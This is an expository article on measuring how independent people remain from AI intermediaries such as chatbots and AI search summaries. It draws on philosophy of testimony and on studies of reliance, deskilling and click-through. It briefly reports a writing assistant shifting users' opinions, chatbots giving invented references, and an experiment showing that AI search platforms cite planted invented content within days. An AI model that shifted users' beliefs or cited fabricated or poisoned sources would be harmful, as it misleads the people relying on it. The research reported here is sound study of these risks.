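# Indicators of epistemic independence from AI intermediaries

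## What AI intermediaries are and why their users' independence is measured

An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between a person and the sources of what that person wants to know. Examples include chatbots that answer questions in prose and the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. Older tools gave people a list of places to look, whereas an AI intermediary searches, selects and summarises sources to give an answer. The use of these systems has spread quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Pollsters now also ask how many people get their news from chatbots.

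People have always taken most of what they know from outside sources such as doctors, encyclopaedias and newspapers, and much reliance on AI is probably just as harmless. The worry is that some people may lose the ability to find things out, or to notice a mistake, once an AI system is the only source they know how to use. Researchers want to measure these two kinds of reliance because they look alike to an observer.

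### A health question asked three ways

Suppose a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure wants to know whether she can also take ibuprofen for a sore knee. In a library, she finds a drug reference, checks who published it and when, reads the entry, perhaps compares it with a second book, and works out an answer. A search engine finds and ranks pages for her, but she still has to choose between a health service, a pharmacy chain and a discussion forum, and read the pages she chooses. With a chatbot, she types the question as she would ask a friend and reads a one-paragraph answer.

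| Step | Library | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the question | She does it | She does it | She does it |
| Finding possible sources | She does it, perhaps with a librarian | The engine | The chatbot, if it searches at all |
| Choosing among them | She does it | She does it, from a ranked list | The chatbot |
| Judging author and date | She does it | She does it | Only if she opens the links |
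| Reading the passage itself | She does it | She does it | Only if she opens the links |
| Comparing sources | She does it | She does it | The chatbot, or nobody |
| Wording the answer | She does it | She does it | The chatbot |

The entry "or nobody" matters because a chatbot can produce an answer from patterns it learned in training, without looking anything up, and the answer reads much the same either way. The last two columns are also less distinct now that search engines put AI summaries above their results. A field experiment on Google's version, AI Overviews, has tested how the summaries affect visits to the pages listed below them.

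A *primary source* is the document, dataset, witness or original report on which a claim rests. In the example, it would be the study in which researchers observed patients who took both drugs. The library's reference book is already a step away from that study, so intermediaries are not new. *Reliance* means believing or acting on an answer because the intermediary gave it, without doing the skipped steps oneself.

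*Verification* means checking a claim against evidence that does not come from the system that made it. Reading the leaflet in the ibuprofen box or asking a pharmacist counts, but asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not. Opening a link that the chatbot supplied is a middle case, because the page exists apart from the chatbot but the chatbot chose it. Asking a second chatbot is more doubtful, because the two may well share an error. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models underlie a wide range of applications, and that even separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways.

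*Epistemic independence* is the ability to form, check and correct beliefs without relying on one particular intermediary. A person can have this ability without using it often. A woman who asks a chatbot about her health every day is still independent in this sense if she knows where to find a medical leaflet and would check it when an answer looked odd. She can depend on pharmacists, books and chatbots, provided that she could lose any one of them and still manage. Philosophical accounts of when it is reasonable to take another person's word bear on where harmless reliance ends.

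### Why a loss of independence would matter

If one person cannot check an AI's answer about ibuprofen, the harm is hers and usually small. The argument that losing this ability is a problem for whole societies comes mainly from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes how humans could lose control slowly, without any AI system plotting to take it, whereas most writing on catastrophic AI risk imagines a sudden seizure.

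Kulveit and colleagues argue that large systems such as the economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, since firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread through human minds. If AI can do the work instead, they argue, the need for people shrinks, and so does their power to steer. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, because economic power buys policy and shapes opinion. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody intended it.

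Culture is the link most relevant to AI intermediaries. Kulveit and colleagues define it broadly, to include beliefs and practices as well as art and media, and treat these as variants that compete to spread. Harmful ideas used to be limited by their need for human hosts, because a community ruined by an idea tended to fail, and the idea died out with it. Ideas that AI systems write, select and pass on to each other do not necessarily face that limit. They may also change faster than people can learn to be wary of them, as people slowly did with spam.

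In the milder version of this future, people experience culture through "AI intermediaries that curate, interpret, and personalize content". Life there might be pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence in the states around them. They say this outcome is not obviously bad in itself, but they object that people would be far less able to steer the culture. They add that parts of it might become accessible only through AI, much as most people now need a lawyer to deal with a court. They see a similar difficulty in government, where human review of an AI decision may come to depend on yet more AI. The reviewer would then be checking a system's output with material from the same kind of system, which falls short of verification as defined above.

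Kulveit and colleagues write about civilisations, so applying their argument to one person's habits is an inference. It rests on the public's ability to correct its institutions. People who can find things out for themselves have some chance of noticing that their institutions have stopped serving them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process they describe may undermine the usual means of changing course, and may do harm that people fail to recognise while it is happening. If so, it would be too late to start measuring once the harm was plain.

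*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming, openly or tacitly, that AI progress will continue without interruption while humans lose power. A LessWrong commenter replying to *Gradual Disempowerment* thought the same dynamics were more likely to concentrate power in the hands of some humans, or of plainly misaligned AI systems, than to disempower everybody. The commenter allowed that this view might reflect ignorance of the subject. Kulveit and colleagues offer mechanisms and historical comparisons, but no data showing that human power is already declining.

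The case for measuring independence holds up against most of this criticism, because the indicator would be worth having even if the forecast of extinction is wrong. If power ends up with a few people, those who run the intermediaries that everyone else relies on would be well placed to be among them, and a population that could still check their claims would be harder to mislead.

### What is known about autonomy and reliance

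Bengio and colleagues address the same concern from the individual's side, with more evidence. They define autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, meaning that a person can set goals that reflect their own values and act on them. It consists of authenticity, which requires that the person's values and motives be their own and not the product of manipulation, and agency, which is the opportunity and freedom to act on one's choices. Competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both. An AI intermediary affects competence most directly, because the skipped steps in the table are the ones in which people practise it.

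Delegating mental work to a tool or another person is called *cognitive offloading*. Bengio and colleagues note that it frees attention for other things. They also cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. This is close to the right kind of evidence because it concerns what people could do without the tool, but a before-and-after comparison cannot by itself rule out the effects of other changes in the clinics over the same months. A second study, with 666 participants, linked heavier use of AI tools to lower scores on a scale of critical-thinking behaviours. It is weaker evidence because participants rated themselves and because people who think less critically could be turning to AI more.

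Other evidence concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to trust automated output too much and to discount what contradicts it. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected the wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort, and also when they already thought well of AI. The finding about effort is more useful for designing a measure, because it suggests that people may leave an error in place without believing it, just because fixing it is a nuisance. Bengio and colleagues cite another study in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions toward those the model suggested.

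They acknowledge that this research is limited. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in dealings with AI, and companies give them little access to records of real use. Few studies follow people for long, so it is hard to tell a short adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. They call the idea that individual losses could add up across a society "highly speculative", and nobody yet has a method for detecting such an effect. AI systems can also make difficult subjects in medicine and public health easier to follow, and people often delegate because delegation works. Rules that force people to do without AI would take away some of those benefits. A measure therefore has to identify losses of independence without counting every convenience as a loss.

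### Why adoption figures do not settle the matter

Use is the easiest thing to count, whether as the number of people who have an AI intermediary, how often they open it, or the share of their questions that goes to it. None of these figures distinguishes help from harm. Two people might each ask a chatbot twenty health questions a week. One reads the linked pages, has learned a good deal about her condition, and argues with her doctor on better grounds than before. The other no longer knows how he would find out anything without the chatbot. Their usage logs would show the same twenty questions, and total usage would grow by the same amount if a million people like either of them joined.

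*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short LessWrong post, objects that many proposed metrics fail to separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everybody used AI to write all their code, for example, that alone would not disempower them in any important sense, and plenty of people would welcome the change. Kulveit and colleagues seem to see the same problem. The metrics they propose include the proportion of widely consumed content that humans created, but the first research question on their list is how to distinguish beneficial augmentation from the displacement of human influence.

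The post's author would keep adoption figures but interpret them with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job. The author also suggests asking how well people can predict what a system will do. Formal definitions of power, which roughly count an agent's options, would not be enough. In the author's illustration, someone given a remote control for the universe with unlabelled buttons has not gained much. A commenter made a similar point about music, saying that a piano widens what a person can compose, whereas a programming language for sound waves can produce any sound but does not empower people in the same way.

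The author's most practical suggestion is to test people whose job is to approve AI decisions by sending them cases they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. Their approval rate doesn't show whether they are examining each case or rubber-stamping, because a good system deserves a high rate. Bengio and colleagues report a similar proposal for organisations to run "reliance drills" on their staff. The same test works outside the workplace. If the man with twenty questions were given an answer that a leaflet would show to be wrong, his response would be far more informative than his usage log.

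Another commenter pointed out a limit of this test. Planted cases tend to contain errors that the tester thought of and could easily write down. They also miss institutional failures. An overseer can spot a problem but keep quiet for fear of liability, or the organisation can respond too slowly to a correct warning. A high score shows that people can notice the planted kind of error, but not whether anything happens afterwards.

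### What a usable indicator needs

An indicator needs a defined population, and the choice of denominator can change the result a great deal. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appear among about 0.15% of users active in a given week but in only 0.03% of messages, a fivefold difference for the same behaviour. An indicator of independence might cover adults in one country or nurses in one hospital, as long as whoever reports the figure names the population.

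A measure of independence also needs a comparison. A finding that 40% (an invented figure) of chatbot users fail to trace a claim to its source would mean little without the failure rate before chatbots existed or the current rate among people who don't use them. A baseline from before the tool arrived is best, but for AI intermediaries it is becoming hard to get. Researchers can compare users with non-users instead, though people who avoid AI differ from those who use it in other ways too.

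Users' behaviour should count for more than their opinions where a test can capture it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran an automated analysis of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and looked, among other things, for signs of dependency, such as a user writing "I can't get through my day without you". The vast majority of conversations showed no meaningful potential for disempowerment, which is some reassurance about the kinds of harm that show up in a conversation. But a user who has lost the habit of checking would not write anything like that and may not know it, so self-reports miss this user too.

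Finally, an indicator has to distinguish people the tool has helped from people it has weakened. Usage counts can't do this, and neither could a test that treated any use of AI as a loss.

Four candidate measures meet these conditions at least in part. Reach of sources is whether people can trace an AI answer to its primary source, and whether they do so when it matters. Checking is whether they compare the answer with outside evidence, especially when the answer is wrong. Diversity of channels is how many separate sources of information a person uses and how much one of them dominates. Unaided performance is how well people do a task after the AI is removed, compared with similar people who never had it.

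## When depending on AI is justified and when independence is lost

The four measures can show that a person rarely checks what AI tells her, uses few sources or works badly without AI. Whether she has lost independence depends on how much she should be expected to do alone. Philosophers have long debated this question in work on *testimony*, meaning what people learn by taking someone else's word, and one well-known argument supports a low expectation.

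### Why dependence as such cannot be the harm

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) starts with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but he could not collect it for all of them, because there is too much to learn and much of it takes long training.

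Suppose a doctor has good evidence for a diagnosis and her patient has none. On Hardwig's account, the patient can still rationally believe the diagnosis if he has good reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons to believe it. His reasons are about the doctor, for instance that she ran the proper tests, and they add nothing to the case for the diagnosis itself. A chain of people trusting one another therefore has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

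It is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because people who insist on working everything out for themselves will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who defer to experts. A patient whose doctors disagree should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on the illness. Checking up on the experts doesn't restore his autonomy, because he does it by asking other experts.

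Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Nobody could have done this alone, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper came about.

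He does allow that a lay person may reasonably decline to believe an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to lay people than to fellow experts, who can test the argument. Deference is impossible when a person cannot find out who the experts are.

If Hardwig is right, dependence itself cannot be the harm that an indicator measures. But he allows that a talented enough person could perhaps avoid relying on any given expert, though never on all experts at once. Epistemic independence means being able to do without any particular intermediary, so his argument does not rule it out.

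*Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*, an introduction to the debate, presents the opposite ideal by quoting Elizabeth Fricker's 2006 description of a supposedly ideal knower who "takes no one else's word for anything" and accepts only what she has found out with her own faculties. This ideal is hard to live by, since such a person could not have signed the physics paper. In Sandy Goldberg's milder version, an autonomous person judges on reasons that she has, understands and could explain if asked.

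Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, imagine a graduate student who would fail even the milder version. She has a language model draft the argument of a review article, polishes the phrasing and submits the article, but struggles to defend the argument when asked. Hardwig's patient cannot defend his diagnosis either, but he can say why he trusts his doctor, and he never presented the diagnosis as his own work. Readers of the article will assume that the student holds the evidence, when nobody in the chain of trust does.

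### How a novice can choose whom to believe

If lay people have to depend on someone, they need a way to choose whom. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and cannot judge the subject himself. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was there and how good her eyesight is.

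Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might serve the same purpose for intellectual experts. He wrote about people, and the last column of the table extends his list to chatbots.

| Kind of evidence | Two doctors who disagree | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Whether one answers the other's points and gets no answer to her own | Whether its reasons hold up against an outside source; they will read well either way |
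| Agreement of others | How many other doctors take each side, and whether they judged for themselves | Whether independent sources agree; other chatbots may share its errors |
| Ratings and credentials | Degrees, licences, standing among colleagues | Published tests, if they cover this kind of question |
| Interests and biases | Who pays each doctor | What the company gains, which rarely shows in an answer |
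| Track record | Earlier judgments that turned out right or wrong | Earlier answers that the user has checked |

Arguments give novices limited help because most of what an expert says in support of a view is *esoteric* in Goldman's terms, meaning that novices cannot tell from their own knowledge whether it is true. They can still notice when one doctor rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, which is some sign that the first has greater expertise. Goldman warns against reading much into quick, smooth delivery, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses have it too. His warning applies even more to chatbots, which answer quickly and smoothly whether or not they are correct.

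*Exoteric* statements, whose truth a novice can find out now or later, let the novice judge a source by its track record. A traveller who asks a chatbot for train times learns the next morning whether it was right. A patient who asks about a rare drug interaction may never learn, so she could use the chatbot for years without gaining any reason to trust it on that subject.

Another of Goldman's examples fits AI intermediaries closely. A driver resting in a parked car with his eyes shut hears somebody describe the passing traffic and has some reason to believe the description. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. A chatbot that answers a question about last week's news without searching is in much the same position as the speaker. Users can sometimes discover this by looking for links, and the discovery ought to change what they believe.

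The number of people who agree can also mislead. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and a rumour that reaches the same listener from four people who all got it uncritically from the same source. He doubts that the extra voices add any support. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that agreement does not always have to be independent to count, and that the formal argument that it must depends on an illegitimate assumption. This leaves room for a middle position on AI, in which a second chatbot's agreement is evidence to the extent that it would probably have disagreed if the first had been wrong. That depends on the question and on how much the two systems have in common.

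*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* makes a more sweeping criticism, that novices who cannot settle an issue themselves also can't reliably move from doubt to a better-justified judgment by assessing the experts. If so, a measure shouldn't require ordinary users to pick the better of two disagreeing sources. It would be fairer to test whether they notice the disagreement and withhold judgment.

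Goldman objects that Hardwig treats lay people's trust in experts as blind. This seems slightly unfair to Hardwig's 1985 paper, whose whole argument depends on the patient's reasons for trusting the doctor, but Goldman says far more about what such reasons look like. Researchers can use his list of reasons to decide what to ask when a person says she trusts a chatbot.

### Letting an authority replace one's own judgment

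In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) summarises and defends the argument of her 2012 book, which models epistemic authority on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. If a pharmacist is an authority for a customer, the pharmacist's belief that two drugs clash replaces the customer's own hunches and half-remembered articles rather than being weighed alongside them. Zagzebski calls this *pre-emption*. The customer is right to defer if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the pharmacist than by trying to work it out herself. On this view, deference follows from autonomy, because a self-governing person defers for her own reasons.

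Some critics think the argument is circular, since a customer would need to know pharmacology to recognise an authority on it. The usual reply is that people can judge an expert's competence and honesty without having the expert's knowledge, as Goldman's juror does. John Cottingham raises the harder worry that the moral and religious authorities we pick may share our historical blind spots. Zagzebski accepts that this danger is serious, but answers that nobody has a better alternative than trusting the wisest people they can identify.

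Pre-emption causes trouble with AI because a user who sets her own reasons aside also sets aside the small oddities that could have helped her notice a wrong answer. This may be acceptable with a pharmacist, whose competence changes slowly and whose colleagues would notice serious mistakes. But a chatbot can be excellent on one subject and poor on the next, and the company can replace the model behind it, so a user's good grounds for deferring to it may disappear within months.

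*Warranted dependence* means relying on another's word with good reason to think it reliable. Hardwig, Goldman and Zagzebski disagree about how much reason a person needs and how completely she should then defer, but all three require some reason to think the other party is better placed to know, and a habit of asking is not such a reason.

### Whether a chatbot can testify

These philosophers had in mind experts who know things. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, reports Freiman's proposal that beliefs people get from chatbots are a separate category, *technology-based belief*. They differ from beliefs based on testimony because no human is the source, and from beliefs based on instruments because a chatbot, unlike a thermometer, delivers its content in ordinary language.

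Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give reasons against treating a chatbot's sentences as testimony. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next piece of text from learned probabilities, which they describe as a random walk on a graph. They argue that the same process produces true and false continuations, and that nothing in it distinguishes them. In their view, adding search tools and documents makes the answers look more reliable but does not make the system form beliefs.

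If they are right, Hardwig's formula fails for chatbots, because a chatbot has no reasons of its own for the user to have reasons about. A user can get round this by relying on the people whose documents the chatbot drew on, since they hold the evidence, provided that the answer links to those documents and she opens them. Otherwise she can treat the chatbot as an instrument and rely on how often it has been right, as people do with a thermometer, which has no beliefs either. But a thermometer measures one thing, with an error that its makers can state, whereas a chatbot answers questions about drug doses and capital cities in the same even tone.

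Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term *Epistemia* for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation and people feel they know something without having judged it. In their view, the danger is that a single finished answer makes evaluation optional.

Hardwig gives the best reply. Lay people have never had to evaluate evidence themselves, and a patient who accepts his diagnosis also gets an answer without judging the evidence. This is reasonable because somebody competent judged it and the patient has grounds for thinking so. How a system works also doesn't settle how often it is wrong. A system with no grasp of truth could still give better answers than a tired doctor on some subjects, and only testing can show whether it does.

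This reply justifies relying on systems that somebody has tested on the kind of question at hand, but not when the user has no idea whether anyone has tested them. Epistemia is therefore a fair description of only some chatbot use.

### Control over one's own beliefs

Coeckelbergh writes about *epistemic agency*, people's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. His example is Claire, who grew up in a racist environment, came to believe that white people are superior, and later learns that the belief has no scientific support. She would remain free to drop the belief, but AI could make that harder in three ways. Propagandists could use it to target her. Personalised feeds and search results could leave out people who disagree with her. AI could also keep showing her correlations, for instance between skin colour and success in her society, that look like support for the belief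 even where there is no causal link.

This is a thought experiment, and it fits social media better than chatbots, but it raises a problem that the literature on experts tends to leave out. Goldman's novice has no opinion yet and wants one, whereas Claire already has a false belief and needs to get rid of it. To do that, she has to come across something from outside the system that keeps reinforcing the belief.

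Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat autonomy as a matter of degree. A person can have more or less of each of its typical features, which are figuring things out oneself, trusting others with good reason, forming beliefs without bypassing one's own competences, and believing conscientiously. In their example, Agnes has minimal autonomy when she uses the writing assistant Grammarly at age nine, but her autonomy remains high when she uses it as a professional editor.

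Some experimental evidence suggests that the same AI tool can either weaken or strengthen people's ability to work without it. Kuhn and colleagues report randomised trials by Liu and others in which 61% of the participants with AI access used it mainly to get solutions, and later did worse on their own than before the trial. Another 27% used it for hints and clarification, and they improved. The two groups had similar scores at the start, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may also have been keener to learn.

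Bracker and van Woudenberg also describe *autonomy self-deception*, in which people maintain an illusion of competence while becoming dependent on AI. If this is common, people who are asked whether they could manage without AI will overstate their independence.

### If the tool is part of the thinker

The arguments so far treat the person and the AI as separate. The extended-mind view, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998, holds that thinking can take place in a system that extends beyond the skull to include the things a person thinks with. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the closely related idea of distributed cognition with Edwin Hutchins's example of a ship's navigation team. The knowledge of where the ship is and where it is heading lies in the charts, instruments, roles and conversations taken together, not in any single crew member.

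*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) compares thinking with a bare brain to doing carpentry with bare hands. It argues that AI is becoming part of the self because it shapes what people attend to and how they frame their choices before they consciously deliberate. It also notes that writing, arithmetic and computers all moved mental work out of the head, and that the result was often specialisation without general decline. A defender of this view could argue that a test that takes away the AI measures the wrong thing, because it puts people in conditions in which they never have to think.

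Earlier tools took over separate functions such as memory and calculation, whereas people also use generative AI to explain, weigh evidence and make recommendations. Gutoreva and colleagues fear that people who hand over this work without any structure will lose the ability to evaluate what they get back.

Another difficulty in counting a commercial chatbot as part of someone's mind is that a company runs it. The company can change the model, restrict what it will discuss, raise the price or close the service, all without the user's consent and sometimes without her noticing. The entries in a paper notebook don't change in this way. A defender could answer that brains also fail without anyone's consent, but that is a reason to keep some way of coping. Some people run a model on their own computer, but this protects only them.

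The extended-mind view does improve the test, though. A fair test takes away the AI but leaves everything else the person would normally have, such as reference books, colleagues and a telephone. Testing people without these would penalise them for depending on things they are unlikely to lose.

### When losing a skill costs nothing

In *Who's in Charge?*, their analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give another reason not to worry about every lost skill. They consider people disempowered in a given situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They write that losing a skill disempowers people only when the skill is integral to perceiving accurately, sensing what they value, or acting on it. In their example, a person who loses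 the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining access to GPS is deskilled but not disempowered.

The example works as long as the GPS position is right. Suppose a fault makes the screen show the ship ten miles from its true position. A sailor who can take star sights could discover the error, but one who has lost that skill may believe the screen. If she does, she is disempowered by Sharma and colleagues' definition, because she has a false belief about where she is, which the lost skill could have corrected. Their exception covers this case. But they define disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities, so the two sailors would have looked equally well off the day before the fault. The US Navy has gone back to teaching celestial navigation after dropping it.

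But the sailor may have a depth sounder, a radar or a lighthouse in view. Any of these could show her that the screen was wrong, so she could do without navigating by the stars. People can therefore safely give up many old skills if they keep some way of noticing that the tool is wrong and some way of getting by until it is right again.

Losing the ability to check an AI answer is harder to justify than losing the ability to navigate by the stars. Checking applies in medicine, law and news, and it is how people notice that they need another skill. That makes it integral to perceiving accurately, so Sharma and colleagues' exception should apply to it.

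### Four questions about a person and an AI intermediary

These arguments suggest four questions that separate warranted dependence from a loss of independence.

1. Does her trust follow reliability? She should believe the system more on subjects where it is usually right and less where it is not. *Over-reliance* is accepting AI answers that are wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting AI answers that are right.
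2. Can she check the claim? She needs to be able to reach the primary source, or other evidence that does not come from the system, and to recognise what would count against the answer.
3. Does she have other channels? Claire needed one in order to change her mind, and a patient who doubts his doctor needs a second person to ask.
4. Can she manage without the system? The work may be slower or rougher, but the essential part should still get done.

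A person may be able to check an AI's answer, ask someone else, or know how reliable the system is on that subject. A person who lacks one of these has not necessarily lost independence. Hardwig admits that he might never have the mathematics to check relativity theory, but he has good reason to trust physicists and can ask more than one of them. A person who lacks all three has no way to discover a mistake.

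Marta and Colin are invented clerks who work for two small town councils. Each asks the same chatbot about fifteen questions a week on planning rules and accepts about fourteen of the answers. Their usage logs and acceptance rates look the same.

Marta began by comparing the chatbot's answers with the regulations. She found it reliable about which form to use but not about deadlines, so she now accepts its answers about forms and looks up deadlines herself. When one of its answers gives residents fourteen days to object to a new building, she checks the official notice, which gives them twenty-one, and rejects the answer. She also has the planning officer's number and belongs to an association of clerks. When the chatbot is down for three days, she still sends her letters, though late.

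Colin gets the same wrong deadline and puts it in a letter to forty households. The answer he rejected that week was correct but awkwardly worded. He knows the regulations are online somewhere, but he has never looked for them and would not know which applied. He let his membership of the association lapse because the chatbot was quicker. When the chatbot goes down, he puts the letters aside and waits.

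In a week when the chatbot makes no mistakes, the two clerks do equally good work, and Colin probably does it faster. A supervisor who looked only at the finished letters could reasonably prefer him. Colin could have good reason for most of his trust in the chatbot without becoming a planning expert. If the association tested it on planning questions every few months and told its members where it went wrong, he could rejoin, read the results and look up only the deadlines. He would also have somebody to call when the chatbot was down.

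Marta's position can also get worse without any change in her habits. Her confidence about the forms rests on comparisons she made some time ago, using an earlier version of the chatbot and perhaps under earlier regulations. If she has stopped making them, her position may be closer to Colin's than she thinks.

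## Testing whether people can reach the original sources

Colin would have caught the wrong deadline if the chatbot had named the official notice and he had opened it. He could also have looked for the notice himself if he had known how. Both depended on someone having published it. Each of these conditions needs its own indicator, because a low value on each calls for a different remedy. Otherwise it is easy to treat a fall in clicks as proof that people can no longer find things out, or a row of links as proof that an answer is sound.

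| Condition | Indicator | What a low value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists and is open | Share of AI claims for which a trained librarian can find a source that anyone may read | The claim has no basis, or its source has closed or charges for access |
| The AI names it correctly | Share of AI references that lead to a real page supporting the sentence | The AI intermediary is at fault |
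| The person opens it | Share of AI answers after which people open a source, with a separate count for questions that matter | People are satisfied, busy or too trusting |
| The person can find it without the AI | Share of people who find the source within a set time, with no AI | People lack the skill, or the source is hard to find |

Concern about vanishing sources predates chatbots. In *Theorising notions of searching, (re)sources and evaluation*, Sundin (2025) discusses an example that the information scientist Brian Vickery gave in 1961. When someone asks for the height of Mount Everest, a system can point to a page of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or state the height. A reader who gets the page can judge the encyclopaedia, but a reader who gets only the height needs some prior knowledge to judge it. Google moved towards direct answers by adding panels of facts beside its results in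 2012 and extracts from pages above them in 2016. Sundin argues that a chatbot's text goes further because it has no author or publication history, so readers can only judge whether it sounds plausible. A link to the right source lets them check the author and date.

### Whether the AI names the right source

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, put 30 questions to nine AI systems in July 2025 and collected 1,517 references from the answers. One researcher scored each reference from 1 to 4 on how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was, for a maximum total of 20, and then the two agreed on the scores. ChatGPT and Claude scored highest, at 15.48, and Hunyuan-TurboS scored lowest, at 11.65. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, and DeepSeek gave 2.1.

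These totals do not show how often a system names a source wrongly. When a reference did not exist, the researchers gave it the lowest mark for accuracy and relevance but judged its other qualities from the details it listed. An invented article with a recent date and a famous journal's name could therefore score 14 out of 20, well above Hunyuan-TurboS's average. Qwen had the second-highest score for authority and the lowest for both relevance and accuracy, as would be expected if it attached respected names to answers they had little to do with. The ranking is now out of date, but the same scoring problem would affect newer models.

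A better indicator is whether the cited sources support each sentence in the AI's answer. An auditor tries to open each cited page and records whether it exists and supports the sentence. The auditor should also count factual sentences with no reference, since otherwise a chatbot that backed only two of its twenty claims would get a perfect score. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC came closer to this in a 2025 study of news answers, in which journalists judged both sourcing and accuracy. Poor sourcing was the most common serious fault they found.

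Even a reference that passes this audit can be useless as evidence. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers invented a concept that had never appeared on the web and published posts about it on public platforms. Within seven days, 8 of the 10 AI search platforms they measured had cited the posts. They also paid a vendor $14 to spread an invented research topic, and one AI search platform cited a vendor's page within an hour. That was a single purchase, so it shows that the trick can work but not how often. The references led to real pages, but the people who wrote them had no evidence. Auditors therefore also have to check whether the claim began on the cited page and whether its writer was in a position to know.

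### What people open when an AI has answered

Most evidence on whether people open sources comes from Google, where an AI Overview appears on the same page as the ordinary results. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment on 1,065 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google and do all their desktop browsing in Chrome, and they installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in early 2026.

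The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Over 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure. The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without one.

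In the April 2026 version of the paper, people made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, excluding adverts, when an overview appeared and 0.61 when the extension hid it. In the June revision, according to the trade site PPC Land, the figures were 0.37 and 0.62 over 68,089 searches, or 39.8% fewer clicks with the overview. With the overview, 73% of searches ended without such a click, compared with 54% without it. Where Google offered no overview, the two groups behaved alike. Both groups gave about the same ratings for satisfaction, information quality and ease of finding information.

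According to the April version, people in the control group each opened about 16 pages from searches with an overview over two weeks. People without overviews opened seven to eight more, or roughly one extra page every other day. The effect appeared only when the overview was at the top of the page. It was larger for people over 37, who made 0.32 more clicks per search without the overview, compared with 0.18 for younger people.

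Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (2026) describes a similar experiment by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University. They tracked 1,100 people for seven days and also found that hiding overviews raised clicks without any detectable loss of satisfaction. The contrast between their conditions was weaker, because Google changed the code of its results page during the study and the extension stopped detecting overviews. It hid 90% of them on the first day, none by the end, and 51.1% overall.

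An earlier and widely quoted analysis, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), used the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. Pew did not randomly assign which searches showed a summary, so the two sets of searches differed in other ways too. Long searches and questions bring up summaries far more often than one-word searches, and might lead to fewer clicks anyway. Pew also re-ran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and the results may have changed by then. Google called the method flawed.

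Agarwal and Sen's data can partly test this criticism. People in their control group averaged 0.63 clicks per search when no overview appeared and 0.38 when one did. This simple comparison, the kind Pew made, gives almost the same gap as the randomised one, so differences between the searches did little to distort the result, at least in this sample.

### Why fewer clicks can leave independence intact

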